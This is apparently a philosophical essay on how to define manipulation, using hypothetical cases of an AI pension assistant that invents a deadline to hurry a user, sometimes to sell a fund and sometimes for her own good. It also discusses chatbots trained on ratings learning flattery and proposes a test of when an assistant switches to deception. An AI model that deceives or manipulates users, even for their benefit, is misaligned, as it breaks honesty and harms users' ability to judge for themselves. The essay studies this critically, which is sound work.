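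Counting autonomy as part of welfare also removes a practical advantage of the interests condition. An evaluator might prefer to look for harm to interests because money and health are easier to observe than the quality of someone's reasoning. If welfare includes autonomy, the evaluator has to assess the reasoning as well before deciding whether the influence did harm.

### Harm to others and gains for the influencer

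Manipulation sometimes harms someone other than the person it influences. In another of Gorin's examples, Henry wants to discredit a colleague, so he tells her falsehoods about his own field. She repeats them to other experts, who conclude that she is incompetent. Gorin says that Henry has manipulated the experts as well as her. The experts are barely harmed, but her reputation is ruined. A definition that requires harm to somebody, not necessarily the target, could count what Henry did to the experts as manipulation.

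This wider clause would still exclude the nurse and the assistant in Case B, who harmed nobody. It would also defeat the purpose of the self-interest condition in Barnhill's definition. Rove's advice about re-election leads to a war, so if harm to other people could replace harm to Bush, Rove would be manipulating him simply by telling him what would win votes. The war is a good reason to condemn the advice, but it doesn't change how Rove influenced Bush.

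Benefit to the influencer is another possible substitute. Posner describes the manipulator as transferring something from the victim to himself, which suggests treating the influencer's gain as a sign of the target's loss. The gain is often easier to observe. A company's records show what it earned from selling Maya a fund, whereas her loss depends on what she would otherwise have done. But either can occur without the other. The salesman profits from the car that his customer enjoys. Gorin describes an employee, worried about a bad performance review, who praises his boss's work only to win her favour. He happens to believe the praise, and it is hard to say what she loses. Conversely, someone who manipulates an old rival out of spite may ruin him and gain nothing.

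In a list that Barnhill reproduces, the philosopher Felicia Ackerman includes the aim of benefiting the manipulator among the features associated with manipulation, but she holds that no single feature is necessary. Sunstein thinks the ethical objection to manipulation is stronger when the manipulator's goals are selfish and when he succeeds in bypassing the target's deliberation. A commission on the fund would therefore give an investigator a reason to check whether Maya lost money, but it wouldn't show that she had.

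## Damage to self-governance as the condition

Under the autonomy condition, influence is manipulation only if it damages the target's self-governance. This condition doesn't depend on what happens to Maya's savings, so it seems to fit Case B, where the assistant lies to her and she gains. Whether it covers Case B depends on what counts as damage. Philosophers have proposed that the damage lies in the target's reasoning, in her ignorance of the influence, or in her attitude to how her choice came about.

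### Bypassing or subverting reason

According to Gorin, the dominant view in philosophy is that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. These are the abilities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's own values, take in new information and act on one's own judgement. Gorin distinguishes four versions of this view and rejects them all. The table lists these four and a newer one by Massimo Renzo, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

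| What the influence must do | Case A: false deadline, loss | Case B: false deadline, gain |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the target's reasoning altogether | Not met | Not met |
| Put her in a state of mind in which her reasoning can't work properly | Met if the hurry stops her thinking | Same as Case A |
| Stop her reasoning from serving her own goals | Met | Not met if she already wanted to save more |
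| Stop her reasoning from leading her to what there is good reason to do | Met | Depends on whether reaching the right choice is enough |
| Make her fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason (Renzo) | Met | Met |

Influence that avoids reasoning altogether occurs mostly in thought experiments. In one by Alfred Mele, a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an unproductive academic into working hard. Ordinary manipulators need their targets to reason. Gorin describes a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to win religious voters, which works only because the voters infer that he shares their faith. Maya likewise has to infer from the false date that she must act by Friday.

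A manipulator can interfere with reasoning by creating a state of mind, as when officials frighten the public before introducing a security bill, or by exploiting a weakness that is already there. In another of Gorin's cases, a very ill patient of ninety insists on an expensive treatment that her doctor thinks would be wasted on her. Instead of telling her that 90 percent of patients survive it, he tells her that 10 percent don't, and she turns it down. He changes her mind without frightening or confusing her, by relying on the framing effect, people's tendency to judge the same figures differently depending on how they are presented.

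The version that appeals to the target's own goals does cover this doctor, because his patient wanted every chance of a longer life. But it misses manipulation that serves those goals. Gorin imagines another doctor, whose patient is so depressed that she struggles to make the decision that fits her own settled judgement. The doctor uses the framing effect to help her make it. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her, but not wrongly. Case B is similar if Maya had long meant to save more and the invented date only got her to stop putting it off.

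If we judge someone's reasoning by what it leads to, the autonomy condition starts to work like the interests condition, and the assistant's lie may no longer count as manipulation because things turned out well. Renzo's version avoids this. Maya did what she had reason to do, but she did it because of a deadline that didn't exist. A defender of the autonomy condition should probably prefer this version, although it leaves open which reasons count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they might be moral or prudential, and might be the reasons the target recognises or the reasons there actually are. An invented deadline is a bad reason on any of these readings, but people will disagree about whether a parent's worry is a good reason to cancel a trip.

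Emotional appeals are a problem for the view that all non-rational influence damages self-governance. Asking a bully to imagine being his victim works on his feelings, and it may be the first time he sees clearly what he is doing. If such appeals damage self-governance, so does nearly all moral persuasion. If they count as rational, we need a way to tell emotions that clarify from emotions that distort, which is close to what the definition was supposed to provide. Renzo's version suggests a partial test, which is whether the feeling fits the facts. A smoker's fear of lung disease is a response to a real reason to stop smoking, but it is a poor reason to buy a vitamin pill that does nothing for the lungs.

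### Manipulating people with good reasons

Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who passes off bad reasons as good ones and cares only whether they work. Gorin replies that someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better. He gives three examples:

- **The inheritance.** Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God. His cousin, who stands to inherit his money, brings him the best arguments for atheism. Jacques considers them calmly, accepts them and kills himself.
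- **The postponed lie.** A man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. Until then he earns your trust with sensible advice and true statements. He has to leave the country before he can tell the lie.
- **The candidate.** A politician cares only about global warming. She campaigns persuasively for whatever other policies are popular, wins, and pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones.

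Gorin concludes that manipulation needn't impair reasoning at all, but the examples don't quite establish this. He accepts that the cousin can be said to exploit a mistake, since Jacques was arguably wrong to think a godless life not worth living. In the other two examples, the targets didn't know what the man or the candidate was planning, and would have wanted to. Gorin answers that the planned lie gave the target no reason for distrust, since it was never going to happen. But nobody knew that at the time, and anyone who found out about the plan would have been sensible to stop listening.

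This defence works only if withholding a relevant fact can damage someone's self-governance. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that it can at least disrespect it. He defines "rational manipulation" by five conditions:

1. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of something true that he might take as important evidence against it.
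4. She deliberately leaves it out, because she fears it will mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

In Breakey's example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discusses abortion with Bob and avoids mentioning some facts about fetal development because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them. Everything she tells him is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey thinks she still wrongs him. Bob presumably wants to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant, so he hasn't consented to her strategy, and the strategy works only if he doesn't know about it. She also fails to treat him as someone who can think through the facts himself.

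He allows many exceptions. A speaker with only a few minutes may keep to her best arguments. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some information from them, and customers expect salespeople to argue for their products. Suppose that in Case D the assistant had kept quiet about a recent market crash so that Maya wouldn't panic and choose a fund too cautious for her age. This would be rational manipulation if she took the assistant for a neutral adviser, but probably not if she knew that it worked for the fund's seller.

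However, Anna can disrespect Bob's autonomy without damaging it. If the facts about fetal development would have misled Bob, he may reason better without them. Breakey's argument is strongest as a criticism of how Anna treats Bob, and a defender of the autonomy condition still has to show that this treatment makes Bob's thinking worse.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. As Klenk quotes them, influence is hidden when people aren't consciously aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware" of it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. On their account, an attempt that the target recognizes is not manipulation.

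This definition captures framing effects and gaslighting. It also distinguishes manipulation from coercion, since a mugger wants his victim to know about the gun. Cases A and B both seem to qualify, because Maya knows that the assistant is urging her to act by Friday but not that it made up the date. The verdict is less clear if the pension scheme's website gives the real rules. Maya could then have exposed the lie in a minute, so on a strict reading the influence wasn't hidden, though it would be strange if a lie stopped being manipulative because it was easy to check.

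Guilt trips and nagging are harder to accommodate, because the target usually knows exactly what is going on. The target also knows in one of Gorin's cases, where a man is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding that he wants her to relapse. She relapses, and he gets the job. Klenk adds an online example, in which a woman sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She works in marketing and knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

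One way to save the view is to require only that the influencer's intention be hidden. Radim Belohrad takes this position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone doesn't hide that he wants it.

Nagging is a problem for the reason-based versions too. A parent who buys the phone for peace and quiet has a real reason, and may have weighed it well. Noggle has recently answered that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement. That fits the exhausted parent who gives in and regrets it, but not the one who calmly decides that a quiet house is worth buying a phone for.

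Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, then a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated him if the buyer sees through the appeal. He finds it implausible that whether manipulation occurred should depend on the target's reaction, especially when the target finds out by luck. He also worries that legislators will prefer educating the public to restraining manipulators. The objection about the target's reaction applies to every version of the autonomy condition, since Maya's self-governance is equally undamaged if she ignores the deadline. As with the interests condition, a defender can reply that the salesman only attempted to manipulate the buyer.

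### Choices the target would disown

Another approach is to consider whether the target endorses her choice. Harry Frankfurt's influential account distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires about which desires to act on. A smoker who wants to be free of his craving but gives in to it isn't governing himself. Someone who deliberately strengthened that craving has damaged the smoker's autonomy by bringing his first-order and second-order desires into conflict.

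A manipulator can get around this by changing the second-order desire. Gorin imagines subliminal messages that make a woman want to slap her friend and also want to be the kind of person who wants this. Her desires now agree, so by Frankfurt's standard she acts autonomously when she slaps her friend. Gerald Dworkin tried to prevent such results by requiring that a person come to endorse her desires independently, without manipulation or deception. That requirement may be a sound addition to a theory of autonomy, but it doesn't help define manipulation, because we would need to know what manipulation is before we could apply it.

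John Christman's historical account, published in 1991, avoids the word. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three things are true:

1. She didn't resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
3. Her self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

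In Case A, Maya would surely have resisted if she had noticed that her wish to buy the fund came from an invented date. In Case B, the assistant damaged her autonomy if she would have been annoyed and put the decision off again. If she would have laughed and gone ahead, Christman's test gives no reason to think it did. Two people could therefore hear the same lie and save the same amount, and the assistant would have manipulated only one of them. That may be acceptable, since people differ in what they mind, but it means a developer can't tell from a transcript alone whether the condition is met.

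Gorin thinks accounts of this type can't exclude manipulation. Whether someone resists a new desire depends on her other attitudes, and a manipulator may have shaped those too. The requirement about self-reflection rules out brainwashing, but not the cafeteria manager who puts his most profitable dishes first, or Jacques's cousin, whose arguments made Jacques more reflective. But Gorin sets aside the hypothetical half of Christman's first condition, which is the half that matters most here. A diner who learned why the expensive lasagne came first might well resist choosing it. If he wouldn't mind and would still choose it, it is less obvious that anyone has manipulated him.

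### Buss's objection

Sarah Buss argues that autonomy has relatively little to do with our duty not to manipulate or deceive one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. First, she holds that manipulation doesn't take away its victim's ability to choose, and usually depends on the victim making a choice. Second, she denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulative influence. Her main example is courtship, which often involves, and may even require, much behaviour that we could fairly call manipulative.

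If self-governance means only making one's own choices, the first part succeeds, and Maya governs herself even in Case A. Buss accepts that manipulation can keep people from governing themselves "with an accurate understanding" of their situation, so the disagreement is about whether self-governance requires such an understanding. A ship's captain with a forged chart still gives every order, but whoever forged the chart may have decided where the ship ends up. The encyclopedia replies similarly that false beliefs can make someone less able to achieve her chosen ends, even if her values and powers of reasoning are intact. This reply seems enough for Cases A and B, where the manipulation relies mostly on the invented date.

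The point about courtship concerns whether manipulation is wrong. Someone can agree that flirtation is welcome and still think it clouds judgement. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan also suggests that autonomy is less central to small-scale personal relationships, though it still constrains them. We can't infer anything from this about advice from a pension assistant, whose user has asked for help with a decision.

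### Gibert's objection and a reply

Gibert attacks the link between impaired reasoning and wrongness more directly. Her Reductive View is that manipulation is wrong if, only if and because it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by giving additional reasons, in a way that infringes one of the person's other rights against interference. In a summary reprinted by Soziopolis, a German social science website, she says her answer concerns autonomy only in that it invokes these rights. People sometimes call them "autonomy rights", but they aren't rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

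Gibert's argument rests on cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse without, in her view, doing anything wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A lawyer calls a charismatic expert witness to win over the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, and he takes a reckless shot. She thinks a business negotiator may flatter the man across the table but may not shame him by bringing up sensitive facts about his past, and that the difference lies in which other rights he has.

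In the unpublished manuscript *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) replies that manipulation is wrong by default, meaning it needs a special justification. He points out that many people object to the tactics Gibert considers innocent. Some writers on negotiation reject bluffing, lawyers argue about how far they may go for a client, and rugby referees can penalise players who fake injuries. Where the tactics are acceptable, he thinks a convention explains why. Boxers may knock each other out, but this doesn't show that knocking people out is generally fine.

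Gibert anticipated this kind of answer and asked why it is still wrong to shame negotiators if they have given up their right not to have their reasoning made worse. Parmer replies that people often give up one right and keep others. For example, if I let you into my house, you still may not break down the door. Similarly, the flattered negotiator can still complain about privacy even though he has given up his complaint about manipulation.

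This answer and the comparison with boxing are convincing, but Parmer's reply is weaker in the saleswoman's case. He treats sales like negotiation, though a customer who walks into a shop to buy a tie hasn't obviously entered a contest. Parmer also has to say both that these tactics are controversial and that conventions permit them. He reconciles these claims by treating the controversies as disputes about what the conventions should be.

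Gibert has her own difficulty with a case in which Molly truthfully tells Tom that their friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom is short, and Molly wants him to conclude wrongly that Sue isn't interested. Gibert explains the wrong by saying that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights and seems to add a right when she needs one. Without such a theory, it is hard to know what the Reductive View implies about new cases.

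In Case B, Parmer and Gibert could agree that the assistant acted wrongly, since it misled Maya. They would differ if it had told her no lies but had listed the highest contribution rate first to make the others look small. Parmer would ask for a justification, whereas Gibert would see nothing wrong unless Maya had a right not to be treated that way. Neither position refutes the autonomy condition as a definition of manipulation. Gibert's examples are meant to show manipulation that makes reasoning worse without being wrong, so they count against the inference from "manipulative" to "wrong" but not against the connection between manipulation and impaired reasoning.

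### How much damage is enough

The saleswoman's customer also shows how little impairment an influence may cause. Most influence has some such effect, so the condition needs a threshold.

The threshold for damage seems better set by how far the target could still notice and correct the influence's effect than by whether the influence changed the decision. Gorin assumes that the decision did change when he says that the doctor manipulated his elderly patient. But a friendly smile can change a close decision with little effect on anyone's reasoning, and a false deadline can panic someone who would have chosen the same fund anyway. A customer who has seen the suits can still compare the price of a tie with prices elsewhere, while Maya, who believes she has until Friday, has less time to check and no particular reason to. On this test, damage is a matter of degree, and any exact cut-off will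 be somewhat arbitrary.

The amount of damage to self-governance can't alone determine whether an influence is manipulative, because the same damage can happen by accident. Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberate framing is harmless because some framing is unavoidable. A doctor, for example, has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but a man still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

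Defenders of the autonomy condition also have to decide whether one impaired choice counts when the person's capacity to choose survives. If only lasting damage counted, neither Case A nor Case B would be manipulation, nor would most guilt trips and sales tricks. The condition therefore has to apply to single choices. This creates a problem when the trick supports the target's own decision. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into staying away. A defender can say the trick was justified because it impaired her reasoning for an evening but protected her autonomy for years, though an honest method would have been better. Someone who thinks it is wrong to damage a person's autonomy even to give her more of it later will reject that justification.

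## Manipulation defined by the influencer's conduct

Some philosophers hold that manipulation need not harm the target's interests or autonomy. On their view, influence is manipulative because of what the influencer is trying to do or why he chose his method. An attempt can therefore be manipulative even if the target benefits or doesn't respond. These accounts depend on what the influencer thinks, so it helps to begin with a human adviser instead of Maya's AI assistant.

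### Noggle's account

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* defines acting manipulatively as trying to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that, "as the manipulator sees it, are not ideal for the victim". Under Noggle's ideals, which Barnhill borrowed, beliefs should be true, desires should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to whatever matters most in the situation.

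Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains why Noggle measured the influence against the manipulator's own ideals. Reasonable people disagree about whether an insult calls for anger or mere annoyance, and there may be no objective answer. The target's ideals are also unsuitable, because an influencer who didn't know them couldn't tell whether he was manipulating her. Using the influencer's ideals also makes manipulation resemble lying, since on Noggle's view a liar says what he believes to be false, whether or not it is.

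The adviser in Case A knows there is no deadline and tries to make Maya believe in one, so he acts manipulatively. This is true even if she ignores him, because the definition concerns the attempt. In Case B he thinks saving more is ideal for her, but he presumably doesn't think it is ideal for her to believe falsehoods about her pension, so he acts manipulatively there too. But suppose he has misread a letter and thinks the fund closes on Friday. Maya then hurries because of the same false date and loses the same money, but he hasn't acted manipulatively, because he was trying to tell her the truth.

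Noggle later restated the account to cover pressure, such as nagging, as well as trickery. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, he treats both as attempts to get someone to make a mistake. His book *Manipulation* (2025) defends this theory, which he calls the Mistake Account, and applies it to gaslighting, flattery, nagging and emotional blackmail.

Calling the result a mistake leaves open who decides what counts as one. Werner notes that the newer account seems neutral on this, although Noggle has described it as an extension of the 1996 paper, not a revision. The answer matters when the influencer is sincere but has bad ideals. A racist who stirs up a mistaken fear of another group isn't trying to produce a mistake if he thinks the fear is justified.

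### Werner's objection

Noggle accepted in 1996 that such a racist doesn't act manipulatively if he is sincere. Werner thinks this is hard to believe in a variant of the example, where a racist school principal speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group to make her afraid and stop her thinking clearly. The principal sincerely believes that fear and submission are ideal for her. By his own standards he is improving her state of mind, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her.

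Werner's extreme case is Egon, who thinks that other people's ideal condition is whatever serves Egon. He lies to them and plays on their emotions, but he can never lead them away from what he considers ideal for them, so he can never manipulate them. Most people who misjudge what is good for others are less selfish than Egon, but the more self-interest distorts their view, the less often their behaviour counts as manipulative, though we would expect the opposite. The adviser in Case B could likewise avoid counting as manipulative if he sincerely thought that procrastinators are better off believing in deadlines.

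Werner also argues that the account counts some conduct as manipulative when it isn't. One day, out of professional habit, the principal treats the student respectfully and teaches her something, though he still thinks she would be better off ignorant. Werner says the account implies that he manipulates her. This objection seems weaker than the others, because Noggle's definition requires an attempt to lead someone astray. The principal knows that he is moving her away from his ideal, but he isn't trying to.

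Werner's deeper objection is that Noggle can't stay neutral about whether the influencer's ideals are valid. The ideals have to be about what is good for the target, and we can't tell whether a belief is about that without asking whether it is at least plausible. Werner gives the example of a book that claims to be a biography of David Hume but recounts the life of Aretha Franklin. At some point, the title isn't enough to make the book a biography of Hume. Similarly, the principal's idea of what is good for his student may really be an idea about his own power.

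The same problem affects an influencer who wants to avoid manipulating anyone. Suppose Maya's adviser is a keen saver, but she would rather travel while she is young. He could ask what he would want in her position, which ignores how she differs from him. Or he could ask what he would want if he had all her values, but then he is applying her ideals rather than his own. Noggle's account gives him no way to choose between these questions or to combine them.

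In 2018 Noggle suggested using the influencer's ideals to judge individuals and objective standards to judge policies, such as having doctors nudge their patients. Werner replies that nothing would then connect the two uses of "manipulation". Objective standards also pose a problem because, under them, someone could manipulate a friend by encouraging an attitude that both of them considered ideal after careful thought.

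A mixed standard might work better, one that holds everyone to truth in matters of fact and uses the influencer's ideals only where reasonable people disagree, for instance about how much guilt is appropriate. The adviser in Case B would then act manipulatively because he knows the date is false, even if he thinks false beliefs help people who put things off. This standard wouldn't settle the case of the principal, who can frighten his student without saying anything false.

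### Klenk's account

Klenk looks for the fault in how the influencer chose his method. According to Klenk's 2021 article *(Online) manipulation*, someone acts manipulatively if and only if two things are true:

1. He aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. He disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have to do, think or feel it.

Klenk calls this careless influence, meaning that the influencer doesn't care whether his methods show the target any reasons. Iago plots carefully against Othello, but he is careless in this sense because he doesn't care whether his hints show Othello any real reason for jealousy. A careless influencer may still care whether the target has reasons. A parent, for example, may know that a child has good reason to go to bed and still use whatever gets her there fastest. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*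 compares the manipulator to a bullshitter in Harry Frankfurt's sense, who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true.

A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to recognise reasons she has and therefore act on them. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this, as arguments can, so someone who shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung to help him recognise and act on his reasons to quit isn't manipulating him.

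Klenk developed the account partly because of cases that the 1996 definition seems to miss. In one, a husband who is a terrible cook threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats his food. She may have good reason to be alarmed, so he needn't be trying to give her a faulty belief or emotion. In another, a politician who cares nothing for the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. The husband and the politician both choose what works, and would have chosen it whether or not it revealed any reasons.

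The two accounts agree about the false deadline but disagree about sincere people who use whatever works and cynical people who use good arguments.

| The influencer's conduct | Noggle (1996) | Klenk |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a deadline to sell a fund (Case A) | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Does the same, but Maya ignores it | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Invents a deadline to make her save (Case B) | Manipulative | Manipulative |
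| Honestly believes in the deadline and mentions it as a reason to hurry | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Thinks racial fear is justified and uses whatever images frighten people most | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| Gives accurate reasons (Case D), but only because they work | Not manipulative | Manipulative |

Noggle and Klenk also disagree about sulking. Noggle held that a child who sulks because he really believes he deserves more attention isn't acting manipulatively. Klenk counts sulking as manipulation when the sulker is so absorbed in getting what he wants that he doesn't try to give reasons, even if he doesn't realise it.

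### Does carelessness cover too much?

A job applicant would wear a smart suit whether or not the interviewer could learn anything about his abilities from it, so on Klenk's account he seems to be manipulating the interviewer. Klenk accepts that lovers, parents and joking friends often manipulate one another, and he treats whether this is wrong as a separate question. His position is consistent, but it makes the label "manipulation" less useful to a company that wants to know which of its chatbot's messages to worry about.

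Case D is a more serious problem. Maya gets accurate, balanced reasons, thinks them over and benefits, but on Klenk's account the adviser has still acted manipulatively if he would have lied had lying worked better. Klenk says that a marketer can put up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits without caring about the aims of the people who read it. On his account, though, the poster avoids being manipulative only if the marketer wants it to show people reasons. Many marketers would replace it with a catchy tune if the tune sold more. We can criticise that attitude, but it is odd to say that it makes a truthful poster manipulative.

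Klenk also wants to distinguish manipulation from coercion, and the cynical politician makes this difficult. A mugger doesn't care about showing people reasons for its own sake, but he needs his victim to see that she has a reason to hand over the wallet. If caring about reasons only as a means is enough to make the mugger's conduct non-manipulative, the same should be true of the politician, whose arguments win votes only if voters find them convincing. If caring about reasons in this way isn't enough, the mugger is a manipulator too.

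*Interpersonal Manipulation* also counts influence as manipulative if its method wouldn't in fact reveal reasons. This seems to be a mistake, because it implies that a teacher who tries hard to explain fractions but only confuses her pupils is manipulating them, as is the adviser who misread the letter. The 2021 definition avoids this result because it depends only on what the influencer cares about.

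### Manipulation meant to make people feel better

Someone can manipulate people without wishing to harm or profit from them. Kate Manne discusses such cases in *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a paper she gave at Bowling Green State University's workshop *Manipulation* (2012). Her main example is the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness. Amélie brings two people together as a couple and convinces a widow that her husband, who had left her before he died, wanted to come back. Manne finds this creepy even where it succeeds, and thinks the people involved would have a fair complaint if they found out.

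Manne locates the fault in the attitude of manipulative people, who see others as playthings and try to get them to think, feel or act in fairly specific ways. Her definition is moralised because it requires that they do so "wrongly". Like Noggle, she counts failed attempts as manipulative behaviour. Noggle's account easily covers Amélie's lie to the widow, but her matchmaking is a harder case because she may consider falling in love ideal for both people. Klenk's account covers the matchmaking if Amélie chose her scheme without caring whether it showed the couple any reason to be together.

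Manne also offers a theory of welfare on which pleasure, love and other goods benefit a person only if she is willing to have them, and to have them in the way she gets them. This would make Amélie's project pointless. If Maya wouldn't be willing to be tricked into saving, then on this theory her larger pension in Case B doesn't benefit her. That is hard to accept if she later lives on the money and is glad of it. Even if the theory is right, an unwanted good may leave her neither better nor worse off, so it doesn't follow that the trick harmed her.

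Some American states require women to view an ultrasound before an abortion. Manne calls this emotionally manipulative, although the image deceives nobody. She objects that legislators aim to change a decision the woman has already made, not to help her make it. On Noggle's 1996 account, legislators who sincerely think guilt is appropriate don't act manipulatively. On Klenk's account, the answer depends on whether they chose the image to show women a reason or because they expected it to be effective.

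### When the influencer is a machine

All these accounts refer to what the influencer wants, believes or cares about, and it is unclear whether an AI system wants, believes or cares about anything. To apply Noggle's account to Maya's assistant, we would have to know whether it has any conception of an ideal state of mind for her. Applying the accounts to the company instead doesn't always help, because its staff may have trained the assistant to sell funds without ever thinking of false deadlines. In that case, nobody at the company intended Maya to believe one.

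Klenk's account seems easier to apply because the manipulator's fault is a lack of care about whether a method reveals reasons. The account still refers to aims, but Klenk also states it as a conditional, on which a manipulator would have chosen the same method even if that method had revealed no reasons. This can be true of a machine whether or not it has a mind. A recommender system that developers train to get clicks is careless by design in this sense. It selects whichever video it predicts the user will click on, and would select the same one whether the video informed him or just made him angry, provided the prediction was the same.

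Training on approval is less clear-cut. Developers ask people to rate a chatbot's answers, then adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Raters often prefer well-reasoned answers, so the chatbot may learn to give reasons. But if flattery gets the same rating, the training doesn't favour reasons over flattery. A developer could tell raters to reward answers that help users judge for themselves, but the chatbot might then learn only to give answers that look helpful to raters.

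If every system that pursues a target without regard to reasons is careless, the account again covers too much, since it would include a recommender that offers only sound lectures because its users happen to click on them. It may be more useful to treat carelessness as a matter of degree. Klenk suggests that causal models could be used to identify manipulation by examining how an influencer's choice of method depends on whether a method that reveals reasons is available. An evaluator could let Maya's assistant choose between an honest reminder and a false deadline, vary how much more effective the deadline is, and record when the assistant switches to it. An assistant that never switched would be showing the care Klenk has in mind, or at least behaving as if it had that care.

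In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) instead asks what it is to *be* manipulated. He argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it "in the relevant sense". He imagines replacing Iago with a cyborg and argues that whatever is wrong with Othello's beliefs would stay the same. Even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello could complain about how he came to believe it. On this account, if Maya has a right not to be misled, she is manipulated in both Case A and Case B, whatever the assistant is.

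This view avoids the dispute about machine minds, but it requires a theory of what people are owed, which Klenk's account of manipulative conduct was meant to do without. It also depends heavily on the words "in the relevant sense", because someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint also acts because of an injustice. It covers only behaviour that the influence produced, so it doesn't apply when Maya ignores the deadline.

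## Manipulation for the target's own good

The two conditions differ most sharply in Case B, where the assistant invents a deadline and Maya ends up with a better pension. The assistant has manipulated her if manipulation must damage her self-governance, but not if it must leave her worse off on balance.

Someone who calls this manipulation may still think the assistant did the right thing, but Maya's gain alone doesn't show that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that few if any people defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms the target. On that view, there would be no objection to tricking people for their own good.

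### Paternalism

Interfering with someone's choices for her own good, without her permission, is paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) gives Gerald Dworkin's conditions for one person to act paternalistically towards another:

1. What he does interferes with her liberty or autonomy.
2. He does it without her consent.
3. He does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

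Case B fits these conditions if we treat the aim developers gave the assistant as its own. Lying is one of Dworkin's clear examples of interference. The third condition is demanding. A pension provider that also earned a fee on every extra pound would fail it, because its motives would be mixed. Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strict.

Paternalism doesn't have to be manipulative. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets openly restricts what they may do and leaves their thinking alone.

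Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes only when people choose means likely to defeat their own goals, from strong paternalism, which also overrides goals the paternalist considers mistaken. The false deadline is weak paternalism if Maya wants a comfortable retirement and keeps putting off the paperwork, but it is strong paternalism, and much harder to defend, if she would rather spend the money on travel while she is young.

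Soft paternalism is more restrained than either. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and doesn't understand our warnings. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. Maya has never read her pension's terms, so a soft paternalist might let the assistant insist on explaining them before she decides, but wouldn't let it make up a new term.

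### Which nudges count as manipulation

Most of the debate about benevolent influence concerns nudges. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) quotes the standard definition by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, on which a nudge is any feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Nudges work in very different ways, and the autonomy condition applies differently to different kinds.

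| Type of nudge | Pension example | When it damages self-governance |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A yearly statement of Maya's likely income in retirement | If the choice of facts misleads her |
| Default | Her employer enrols her at 8 percent unless she picks another rate | If she doesn't know about it or can't easily change it |
| Framing | "You are losing £50 a month of your employer's money" instead of "you could gain £50" | If the wording decides the matter and the sum doesn't |
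| Emotional pressure | A picture of a lonely pensioner in a cold flat | If the fear is out of proportion to Maya's real prospects |

These differences don't matter under the interests condition. If a nudge leaves Maya better off, and was likely to, it isn't manipulation, whether it worked by informing her or by frightening her. Only the version of the condition based on typical harm could distinguish between the four.

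Defaults are the hardest of the four to classify under the autonomy condition. One employee may accept the 8 percent because she takes it as a recommendation from someone who knows about pensions, in which case the default engages her judgement. Another may never open the form, and the default then depends on her not using her judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that there is no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. It adds that even plain information steers people by what it includes. For instance, nutrition labels may lead shoppers to put health ahead of taste.

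Dworkin reports that defenders of nudging reject methods, such as subliminal messages, that would defeat themselves if anyone publicly advocated them. The false deadline is such a method, although it might fit the literal definition of a nudge, since Maya keeps all her options and none of them costs more. A provider can't expect anyone to hurry after announcing that it invents some of its deadlines, but it can announce its default rate and still expect many people to keep it.

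### The defence of benevolent steering

A defender of steering people for their own good can argue as follows:

1. Every choice has to be presented in some way, and the presentation will influence people whether or not anyone intends it to.
2. People make predictable mistakes, such as putting off saving.
3. Well-designed steering corrects these mistakes by people's own standards.
4. People remain free to refuse.
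5. It is therefore permissible to steer them.

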